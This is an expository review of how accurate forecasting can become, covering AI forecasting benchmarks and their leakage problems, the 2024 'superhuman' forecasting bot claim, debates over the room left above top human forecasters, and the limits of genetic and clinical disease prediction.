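Even if every question is independent, a long leaderboard is likely to include some systems that score well by luck. If 527 systems were all exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear significantly better than it. Most entries on ForecastBench are clearly worse than the market, so Dominus estimates that 90 could plausibly equal it. About two of those should appear significantly better by chance, and two did, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus used a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. With 527 tests, a single outstanding entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass.

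Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the organizers chose as the human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already ranked high on this leaderboard. The system's score on questions decided after July 2026 would be better evidence.

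### Tests on past events

Hundreds of questions can take months or years to resolve, so many researchers test AI systems on past events, giving them only information from before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcome can leak into such a test.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answers. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 test of past events, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. On one such set, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right without forecasting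 anything.

Search engines can also leak information from after the cutoff. A website may update an article without changing its date, or show recent headlines beside an old story. Later events can also affect how results are ranked. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, a leading result explained how the Electoral College works. That page became relevant to the date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the cutoff. Since a system may run many searches for one forecast, the share of affected questions could be higher.

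Finally, a model's training data may include the outcome. The cutoff dates that developers publish for this data are only approximate. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. Paleka and colleagues caution that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Telling a model to ignore information from its training does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to pretend ignorance.

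Even a few leaked questions can matter because the score differences in dispute are small. Suppose a system scores 0.12 on questions that haven't leaked and 0 on those that have. If 5% of the questions leak, its overall score improves by 0.006. Alur and colleagues treat their system as tied with the superforecasters' median on past ForecastBench questions, where it was ahead by only 0.0034.

Researchers can reduce leakage by using only events that happened after the model's release, and only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. They can also replace live search with an archive of reliably dated pages. The surest method is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do.

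### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, announced a "superhuman AI forecasting bot" called FiveThirtyNine. It was GPT-4o with instructions for searching the news and weighing arguments. Phan, Zeng and colleagues tested it on 177 past Metaculus questions in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024). They reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, and that a bot that performs as well as a crowd is therefore superhuman too.

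The developers relied on GPT-4o's stated training cutoff of October 2023 and on the publication dates of articles to hide the outcomes from the bot. Critics soon challenged both. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A LessWrong commenter searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with a 2023 cutoff, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. After one of the developers commented, the critic confirmed that the bot's code checked when articles had last been updated, but doubted that those dates were reliable.

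GPT-4o's training cutoff was also doubtful. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, pointed out that the model had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

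Halawi then ran the bot on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot was about as far behind the crowd as it was ahead of someone who always said 50%. Halawi published this result informally, and one commenter on LessWrong wanted a second replication before trusting it.

The original result was also weaker than it looked. According to the Metaculus review, the bot's Brier score on the 177 questions was 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It fell to 0.0934 only after the developers rescaled the bot's probabilities with a statistical correction. FutureSearch objects that they did not rescale the crowd's probabilities too. Even after the correction, the bot led by only 0.0018. If the standard deviation per question was 0.1, as in the earlier example, confirming a lead that small would take about 24,000 questions.

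In their announcement, the developers said that by "superhuman" they meant roughly as accurate as a crowd, not better than people in every respect, and they admitted that the bot did poorly on very recent events. But a bot that matches a crowd may still be less accurate than the best forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' scores appeared to be better than the crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. AI systems have since matched strong human teams in live tests, but those results don't strengthen the 2024 evidence.

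Forecasts can be checked for consistency before their outcomes are known. Astral Codex Ten asked the bot whether Próspera, a start-up city in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 residents in 2027, and whether it would have 100,000 in 2028. The bot gave both a 35% chance.

### Trading profits

Some developers offer profits as evidence instead of scores. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that one founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both figures come from the founders themselves, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to share their results.

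Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profit if the account is accurate. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake by N is at most 1 in N, which here is about 1 in 57,000. Unless tens of thousands of people had tried something similar, the bot probably had an advantage over the prices at which it traded. Luck could much more easily explain a 25% gain on the stock market, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges.

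But a trader can have an advantage over some prices without being much more accurate than the market overall. Traders choose their markets, while forecasters in a tournament have to answer every question or lose points. Suppose a bot follows 1,000 markets and has no information beyond the price in 990 of them. In the other ten, news has just raised the true probability from 60% to 95%, and the bot buys before the price moves. Its expected return on those trades is 58%, but if it submitted forecasts for all 1,000 markets, its expected Brier score would be only about 0.001 better than the market's. A person who read the same news an hour later would make the same forecast but no profit, because the price would already have moved.

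This fits the Kalshi founder's account. The founder did not expect to repeat the success, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI traders profit partly from speed and diligence, since they can check hundreds of small markets every week. AI may also be especially good at finance. Preseen's bot beat all the human entrants in a Metaculus contest limited to financial questions. That result is better evidence of accuracy than trading profits are, because the contest scored the forecasts themselves.

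Losses are just as hard to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. On Kalshi, all six lost between 16% and 31%, but on Polymarket the average loss was 1.1%. Profit depends on the timing and size of bets as well as on the forecasts, so a model that forecasts well can lose money by betting badly.

A trading company could measure its accuracy by publishing a probability for every market on a list fixed in advance, along with the market price at that moment. Anyone could then compare the Brier scores of the company's probabilities and the market prices, including on markets where the company chose not to bet.

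## How much room is left above the best human forecasters?

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human teams in live tests. How much further they can improve depends on how far those teams are from the best possible accuracy, and nobody has measured that distance. Much of the debate relies on comparisons with sports betting and chess, although studies of human error offer more direct evidence.

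### The claim that people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is little room. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can far outperform people in only a few real-world mental tasks. Chess is an exception because speed gives computers such an advantage. They say that in many other tasks chance causes a high "irreducible error", and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks, geopolitical forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software tools. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

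The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply that the blogger Scott Alexander helped write, accepts that some error is irreducible but argues there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone guessing the limit in 1980 would have named professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without software, and each guess would have been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the next guess, but it doesn't show how much room is left, because performance also improves on the way to a real limit.

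Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they had never meant the irreducible error was a fixed number. They wrote that it depends on the available data, since better polls allow better forecasts, and on training that helps people use the data. They also expect advances in AI to make human forecasters better, so both sides of the comparison would improve.

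However, better polls raise the limit on accuracy by adding information, while training only brings people closer to the existing limit. If training can still improve forecasts greatly, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then most forecasters are well short of the limit, and the claim can only be true of the best-trained teams. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 results. Those results are compatible with their prediction so far, because the best systems have matched strong human teams without clearly beating them.

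### Football, baseball and films

Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, also expects little room for improvement above the best human forecasters. His evidence is *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), a study he co-wrote at Yahoo. The researchers asked how much better prediction markets are than very simple methods. They chose sports and films because both have many events and busy markets.

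For American football, the crudest method gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. A slightly better model also used the two teams' records over their last 16 games:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate)/2.

If the home team had won 12 of its 16 games and the visitors had won 4, the model gave the home team an 83% chance of winning. The baseball model worked the same way but used a home advantage of 54% and records covering 162 games. For films, the crude method predicted the average revenue for every film, and the better model used the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before the opening.

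The study measured accuracy with the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For forecasts of the chance of a win, this is the square root of the Brier score.

| What the methods predicted | Crude method | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Football, difference in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
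| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets did better, but only by about 3% on the football point difference and 6% on films. The researchers also polled people recruited online, who were paid three cents per prediction and had no incentive to be right. The average answer of those who felt confident still reached 0.47 on football. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

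The football data support this fairly well. Gamblers in Nevada bet over $1.1 billion on the sport in 2008, so bettors had a strong incentive to use any information they could find. The researchers built a model that combined the market's forecast with the identity of the teams, and it was no more accurate than the market alone.

The film data are weaker evidence. An error of 0.65 on this scale means that the market's revenue forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9, while the simple model's were wrong by a factor of 2.0. Neither figure shows whether another method could have done much better, and the simple model ignored budgets, genres and actors, which other researchers had already used.

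Reeves generalizes from these results in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026). He argues that most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best people at forecasting but not much better, at least in the next couple of years. In a footnote, he says "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence.

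### Why politics may differ from football

Alexander replied in August 2026 with Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. His main objection is that sports are designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Advances in prediction will therefore look small in sports.

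He also disputes that the markets' advantage was small. On football, the simple model improved on the crude one by 0.8, and the market improved on the simple model by another 0.4. Using a market therefore helped half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were. (Alexander calls these figures percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about even teams and repeated the analysis for games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the total. The simple model's error was 13.5 points, against 13.0 and 13.2 for the two markets, so the markets' advantage was still only 2–4%. Alexander also reports a result that favors Reeves. He asked an AI coding tool to repeat the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, and it found almost the same small advantage despite far more trading.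 But he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it.

Alexander's best evidence against applying the sports results to politics comes from Metaculus. The football markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50%, while Metaculus's Pros beat that baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The Pros' improvement is already about three times what would be possible if the football results applied to politics.

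This shows that the football limit doesn't apply to Metaculus questions, but not that it's possible to do better than the Pros. Suppose every question were like "Will the US bomb Canada next month?" and had a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who said 1% each time would improve on the 50% forecaster by 0.24, six times the football figure, and no forecaster could do better. The Pros' remaining error is about 0.12, and some unknown part of it is irreducible.

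### Three guesses at the best possible score

Alexander then tries to estimate the ceiling, using a scale based on Metaculus scores. He says his reference points are approximate and that some are guesses that relied partly on AI.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general AI model | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialized AI system | 30 |
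| Metaculus Pros | 35 |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Good Judgment would object to treating the Pros as superforecasters. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* states that the company considers people for superforecaster status only after they have answered at least 100 questions, and that superforecasters' strength comes from combining many people's forecasts. If Good Judgment's superforecasters are better than the Pros, 35 is too low a figure for professional forecasters.

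Alexander's three estimates, which he calls anchors, each assume that the best possible AI will improve on the best humans as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

1. If the advance is as large as the one from simple models to prediction markets in Reeves's study, the AI will score 56.
2. If it is as large as Samotsvety's lead over professional superforecasters, the AI will score 65.
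3. If it is as large as the lead of chess computers over human champions, the AI will score about 85.

He doesn't show the conversion behind the first figure, but a simple calculation reproduces it. Cutting the root mean squared error by 6% multiplies the Brier score by 0.94², or 0.88. If points on the scale correspond evenly to Brier scores, a team that starts at 50, which is 50 points from perfection, would end up 44 points away, at 56. With the 3% from football, it would end up at 53.

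The second figure is Samotsvety's score of 50 plus its 15-point lead over the Pros. For the third, Alexander estimates that chess computers' lead is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, then applies that multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros. Three times 15 is 45, which would give 95 if added to Samotsvety's score and 80 if added to the Pros'. His figure of 85 lies between the two.

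All three results depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. The same steps then give much lower figures:

| Anchor | Alexander's figure | Starting from 50 | Starting from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 56 | 47 |
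| Pros to Samotsvety | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Champions to chess computers | 85 | 95 | 55 |

Changing this one uncertain number lowers the highest estimate from 95 to 55. A more basic weakness is that the anchors only show how large an advance would be if it resembled an earlier one in a different field. The size of that earlier advance has no necessary connection with the lowest possible error for geopolitical questions. Alexander himself adds that if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies, the gain could be "some totally different amount".

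### What the figures mean on an even market

To make the scores concrete, Alexander imagines a prediction market whose traders fall between the Pros and Samotsvety in skill. The market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. He calculates that, on average, an AI that scored 56 would give the event a 54% chance, one that scored 65 would give it 56%, and one that scored 85 would give it 62%.

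These numbers sound smaller than they are, because they average forecasts that moved the right way with forecasts that moved the wrong way. Suppose the AI is calibrated, and on even markets it says 64% half the time and 36% the other half. The event happens in 64% of the first group and 36% of the second. The average probability that the AI gives to events that happen is therefore

0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54.

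So an AI that typically moves 14 points away from the market price would produce an average of 54%, and its Brier score on these questions would be 0.23 instead of 0.25. To produce an average of 62%, it would have to move about 24 or 25 points, and its score would be 0.19.

The potential gain is much smaller on markets that are already nearly certain, because even perfect foresight can barely improve the score there.

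### How good is the chess comparison?

The third anchor is the handicap a human needs to break even with a computer at chess. When computers first overtook the world champion in 1997, one extra pawn would have restored the human's lead. Alexander puts the handicap now at 2.4 pawns and rounds it up to three because computers are still improving.

Results from handicap matches roughly support this for slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with the chess program Leela if it started without a knight, and values that knight at about three pawns. The tournament was small, and its main evidence on this point was a win over a strong player below grandmaster level.

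The gap is larger in fast games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess Queen for Knight Double Knight Odds* (2026), strong grandmasters can win blitz games in which the program gives up its queen for a knight, but typical grandmasters cannot. This handicap is worth about five pawns by the values from Jerusalem. The gap in chess therefore depends on how long humans have to think, and a forecaster with three days for a question may be more like a player in a slow game.

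A bigger problem with the chess comparison is that chess players can see the whole board and no dice are involved, so every mistake comes from not calculating or understanding enough. Forecasters also lack information, such as what a president will decide next month, and they may not be able to work it out from public news however long they think. Chess shows that the best people in a field with centuries of study can still be far from perfect, but we can't infer from it how much of a forecaster's error more thinking would remove.

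Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of computation. That isn't certain, because AI forecasters already read hundreds of sources for one question and combine many separate attempts, and a person has limited time to do the same.

### What human forecasters get wrong

More direct evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which Philip Tetlock's team identified its superforecasters. In 2021, Ville Satopää, Tetlock and two colleagues used the data to separate three sources of error with their BIN model, which stands for bias, information and noise.

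The model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity is above zero. A forecaster gets an imperfect reading of this quantity. Bias shifts all the readings in one direction, so the forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the reading that follows the hidden quantity. Noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons, such as the forecaster's mood or a misleading news story. Researchers can use the data to separate information from noise because information makes forecasts higher for events that later happen, while noise spreads forecasts out equally whether or not the events happen.

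Noise does damage because forecasters mistake it for information and become too confident. In a simple version of the model with no bias, where half of all events happen,

expected Brier score = 1/4 + [arcsin(γ + δ) − 2 arcsin(γ)]/(2π),

where γ is the amount of information, from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge, and δ is the amount of noise. A forecaster with γ = 0.5 and no noise has an expected score of 0.167. Adding noise of 0.2 raises it to 0.207, and removing half of that noise brings it back down to 0.186. None of this changes what the forecaster knows about the world.

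Satopää and colleagues found that noise reduction was important in everything that improved accuracy in the tournaments: training people in probability, putting them in teams, and selecting the most talented. This was surprising for training, which aimed to correct psychological biases. Superforecasters' advantage over ordinary forecasters also came more from lower noise than from noticing things in the news that others had missed.

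This finding doesn't settle how much better than the best humans a forecaster could be. Noise is avoidable by definition, so any noise left in superforecasters' judgments is room for improvement, and an AI system can reduce its own by averaging repeated attempts. But if the best forecasters stand out mainly because they are less noisy, there may be little more information to find, or there may be information that no human has learned to use. We can't use the model to tell which is true, because it measures information against complete knowledge of the outcome rather than against what an ideal judge could learn from the public record.

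### What the gains from averaging show

Averaging forecasts gives a simple way to see avoidable error. For any group of forecasts on one question,

average penalty of the individuals = penalty of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

If two people forecast 60% and 80%, their average forecast is 70%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the penalty for 70% is 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their penalties average 0.50, while the penalty for 70% is 0.49. In both cases, the average forecast does better by 0.01, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

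If forecasters all had the same information and used it perfectly, they would state the same probability, and averaging their forecasts would not improve accuracy. So if people with the same information disagree, at least some of them could forecast better. People with different information may each be making the best possible use of what they have, but one judge with all of it could still do better.

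Adjusting the average can make it more accurate. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces should multiply the two odds of 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. Tetlock's team therefore pushed its combined forecasts toward 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. This improves accuracy when forecasters have different evidence but reduces it when they have all read the same article.

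Even busy markets leave some avoidable error. Alur and colleagues improved on market prices by combining them with their AI system's forecasts, so those prices can't have been as accurate as public information allowed, unless the test leaked later news. The evidence from averaging is stronger than the anchors because it comes from forecasts of real events, but it gives only a minimum for the avoidable error, because errors that all the forecasters share don't show up as disagreement.

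### How accuracy falls with time

The room for improvement also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. In Tetlock's early study of political experts, accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. In the later tournaments, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so it was possible to forecast more accurately at 100 days than ordinary forecasters did.

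Tetlock and three colleagues later examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). They chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders, so there is no single horizon beyond which all political forecasts fail.

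Data from the public websites Metaculus and PredictionBook are harder to interpret. The blogger niplav found that forecasts made long before the outcome were generally less accurate than those made shortly before it. But questions that resolved long after they were written tended to have better scores than those that resolved soon after, and it was hard to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance.

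Both patterns are possible at once because questions with longer time horizons can be easier. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of starting in any given month. Even an ideal judge has an expected Brier score of 0.01 on whether it will start within a month. The chance that it will start within five years is 45%, and the ideal judge's expected score rises to 0.25. The war is almost certain to start within 50 years, so the expected score falls below 0.01. Measuring how the time horizon affects skill therefore requires comparing early and late forecasts on the same question.

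Alexander thinks some long-range questions may leave much more room for improvement than short-range ones. He suggests that someone who really understood both AI and economics could predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, since the answer may also depend on laws and wars that nobody has decided on yet. Still, humans disagree widely on this question and lack understanding as well as data, so the best human forecast could be far less accurate than the best possible one. Tests that resolve within a few months can't settle how much room long-range questions leave.

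Scientists can trace how small errors grow in physical systems such as the atmosphere, but they have no comparable theory for politics. Astral Codex Ten accepts that chaos limits forecasting at some point but argues that the limit could be close to today's best forecasts or very far beyond them.

### If AI stops at the human level

In July 2026 Scott Alexander called forecasting a "great test case" on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if AI reaches the level of top humans and then levels off, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He thought the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

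Reeves rejects forecasting as a test of superhuman AI. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting". He compares Narayanan and Kapoor's example to a claim that AI will never beat humans at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. He accepts persuasion as a more meaningful test.

Reeves has the better argument about what a real ceiling would imply. It would come from the events and the available information rather than the human mind, so it would not apply to mathematics or programming. It would matter for tasks that depend on predicting people and events, such as planning a business or an election campaign.

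A plateau would also not prove that AI had reached the limit of predictability. Language models are trained on human writing and use the same news as human forecasters, and often the same published forecasts. Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these systems reason much as people do, for example by looking at what happened the last ten times something similar occurred. Systems that imitate human methods could level off near the human score and share the errors that all human forecasters make.

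Continued improvement would be easier to interpret. In July Alexander estimated the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, a system that scores 30 would pass the Pros' 35 in about six months and reach about 52 in two years. A 17-point lead over the Pros would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, even though the system would still score below Alexander's lowest anchor.

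Their prediction also covers people who use software tools, and top forecasters already use AI for research. If a human team consults the AI system it is competing against, the two are likely to get similar scores, regardless of how accurate forecasts can be.

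## How accurately could illness and death be predicted?

For most diseases, researchers know how accurate their models have been, but not how accurate a model could be. Rosenthal and Sabuncu point out that medicine lacks tools and experiments for measuring the limits of prediction. Those limits should be easier to find in medicine than in politics, because diseases recur and doctors have millions of cases to learn from, while political forecasters have few comparable events.

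Diagnosis and prognosis have different limits. A patient either has a tumor on the day of the scan or doesn't, so a better test can in principle bring the lowest possible diagnostic error close to zero. A prognosis is a prediction of a later event, such as a stroke within ten years, and the outcome may depend on a future infection, random mutation, or choice of treatment. Better tests improve prognosis too, but they can't record these events before they happen.

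### What a perfect model would score

Medical studies usually report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks someone who gets the disease above someone who doesn't. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 5% risk of a disease, another 1,000 each have a 15% risk, and a model estimates everyone's risk exactly. On average, 50 people in the first group and 150 in the second will fall ill.

In a random pair of one person who fell ill and one who stayed well, the probability that the ill person comes from the high-risk group and the healthy one from the low-risk group is 150/200 × 950/1,800, or 0.396. The model ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both come from the same group is 0.486, and these ties count half. The model ranks the remaining pairs the wrong way round, so they add nothing. The AUC is therefore 0.396 + 0.486/2, or about 0.64.

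No model could do better without new information, although 0.64 looks poor next to the maximum of 1. If the two risks were 1% and 19%, the average would still be 10%, but the best possible model would score 0.75. A model that scored 0.70 in that population would have more room for improvement than one that scored 0.64 in the first population. We therefore can't judge a model by how far its AUC falls below 1 unless we also know how widely the true risks vary.

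The AUC also depends on who is in the study. If researchers add 1,000 people who cannot get the disease to the first population, the perfect model's AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.77, although its predictions for everyone else are unchanged. Mixing young and old people similarly raises the AUC for diseases of old age, so careful researchers calculate it separately for each age group.

### The ceiling for genetic prediction

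Prediction from genes is a rare case in which researchers have derived an upper limit on accuracy. In *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) calculated the highest possible AUC for a prediction based only on perfect knowledge of a person's genetic risk. The calculation needs only K, the share of people who get the disease during their lives, and the heritability h², the share of the variation in people's susceptibility that comes from genetic differences.

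The derivation assumes that everyone has a liability to the disease, which is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. Liability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and people fall ill if theirs exceeds a threshold T. Let z be the height of the curve at T. People who fall ill then have an average liability of i = z/K, and everyone else has an average of v = −z/(1 − K). The highest possible AUC is approximately

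Φ( (i − v)h² / √(h²[(1 − h²i(i − T)) + (1 − h²v(v − T))]) ).

The top of the fraction is the average difference in genetic liability between an ill person and a healthy one. The bottom is the standard deviation of that difference, and Φ converts the ratio into the probability that the ill person has the higher genetic liability.

For breast cancer, Wray and colleagues used a K of 3.6% and a heritability of 0.44. This gives T = 1.80, i = 2.20 and v = −0.08. The fraction is 1.00/0.83, or about 1.21, so the highest possible AUC is 0.89. Even someone who understood the effect of every gene would rank about one pair in nine incorrectly, because environment and luck also affect who gets the disease.

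| Disease | Share who get it | Heritability | Highest AUC from genes | AUC if a score captures a quarter of the genetic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer | 1% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Depression | 10% | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer | 3.6% | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Coronary artery disease | 5.6% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.85% | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Even when the ceiling is high, genetic predictions of who will fall ill can produce far more false warnings than correct ones. For a disease with a heritability of 0.8 that 1% of people get, the formula gives a ceiling above 0.98. Wray and colleagues calculate that a cutoff that catches 99% of future patients would also flag 12% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, that means 99 correct warnings and almost 1,200 false ones.

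The ceiling is also only as reliable as the heritability estimate used to calculate it. Wray and colleagues based their estimate on how often patients' siblings get the same disease. A twin study put the heritability of breast cancer at 0.27, which lowers the ceiling from 0.89 to 0.82 if K stays the same. Twin studies have their own biases, partly because twins share an upbringing as well as genes.

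### Have genetic scores reached their ceiling?

Actual genetic scores add up the small effects of many variants, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA of people with and without a disease. In *Polygenic risk score prediction accuracy convergence*, Henches, Kim and colleagues (2025) built scores for six conditions from 35 such studies and tested them on 392,423 Finns. As the studies grew larger, accuracy rose steeply and then leveled off, most clearly for type 2 diabetes, obesity, breast cancer and coronary artery disease.

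Henches and colleagues interpreted the plateaus by putting different heritabilities into the formula. One came from twin studies and covers all genetic differences. Another covers only the differences that the usual studies can detect, which are mainly common variants. For coronary artery disease, breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease and obesity, the best published scores were close to the common-variant ceiling. (The Alzheimer's figures leave out APOE, a gene with an unusually large effect.) The best scores for type 2 diabetes and asthma were still well below that ceiling.

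The ceiling based on twin data was much higher than the one based on common variants for every condition except breast cancer. Larger studies of common variants would therefore do little to improve prediction of coronary artery disease, but measuring rare variants could improve it a lot.

Breast cancer is harder to judge because its heritability is uncertain. If it is 0.27, current scores are already near the limit for any genetic prediction. If it is 0.44, as Wray and colleagues estimated, the limit is higher and rare variants may still hold useful information. None of these limits applies to a doctor who also knows a patient's age, habits and test results.

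### Ties between simple and complex methods

Outside genetics, the usual evidence for a limit on prediction is that different methods perform equally well. Medical researchers have long used logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns, so if it does no better, both may have reached the limit.

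*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both machine learning and logistic regression. It found no average difference between them in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. If regression had an AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval for machine learning would run from about 0.71 to 0.78. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, equivalent to an AUC of 0.81 against 0.75 for regression. The most common problem was a flawed or unclear test procedure, such as tuning a model on the same patients later used to test it.

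These results reflect the methods and data of their time. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 possible predictors, and most of the neural networks had a single hidden layer. Christodoulou and colleagues also excluded predictions from images, signals and other data with very many measurements, where complex methods could help most. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, a tie between simple and complex methods may mean only that there were too few cases to learn from.

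Small studies still find no clear difference between machine learning and other methods. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compares methods for predicting recovery from an operation for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and the best machine learning method had 0.885, but with only 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reviews models for predicting a complication of stomach cancer surgery. Machine learning did better there (0.846 versus 0.775), but the difference was not significant and the comparison included only two machine learning studies.

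### Models trained on whole medical histories

Newer models use data from far more patients. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to predict diagnoses instead of words. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It uses a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and of death.

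A separate team in Boston built a model called ALADYNOULLI, which combines diagnoses with genetic scores and covers 348 diseases. *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the developers applied it to over 683,000 patient records from three American and British collections. The physician Eric Topol gives the model's result for coronary disease in *Sarah Urbut*, an interview with one of the developers.

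| Model | Prediction | AUC | Older clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | Next diagnosis, average over diseases | 0.76 | |
| Delphi-2M | Diagnosis ten years later, average | 0.70 | |
| Delphi-2M | Death as the next event | 0.97 | |
| ALADYNOULLI | Breast cancer within one year | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| ALADYNOULLI | Coronary disease within one year | 0.89 | 0.68 |

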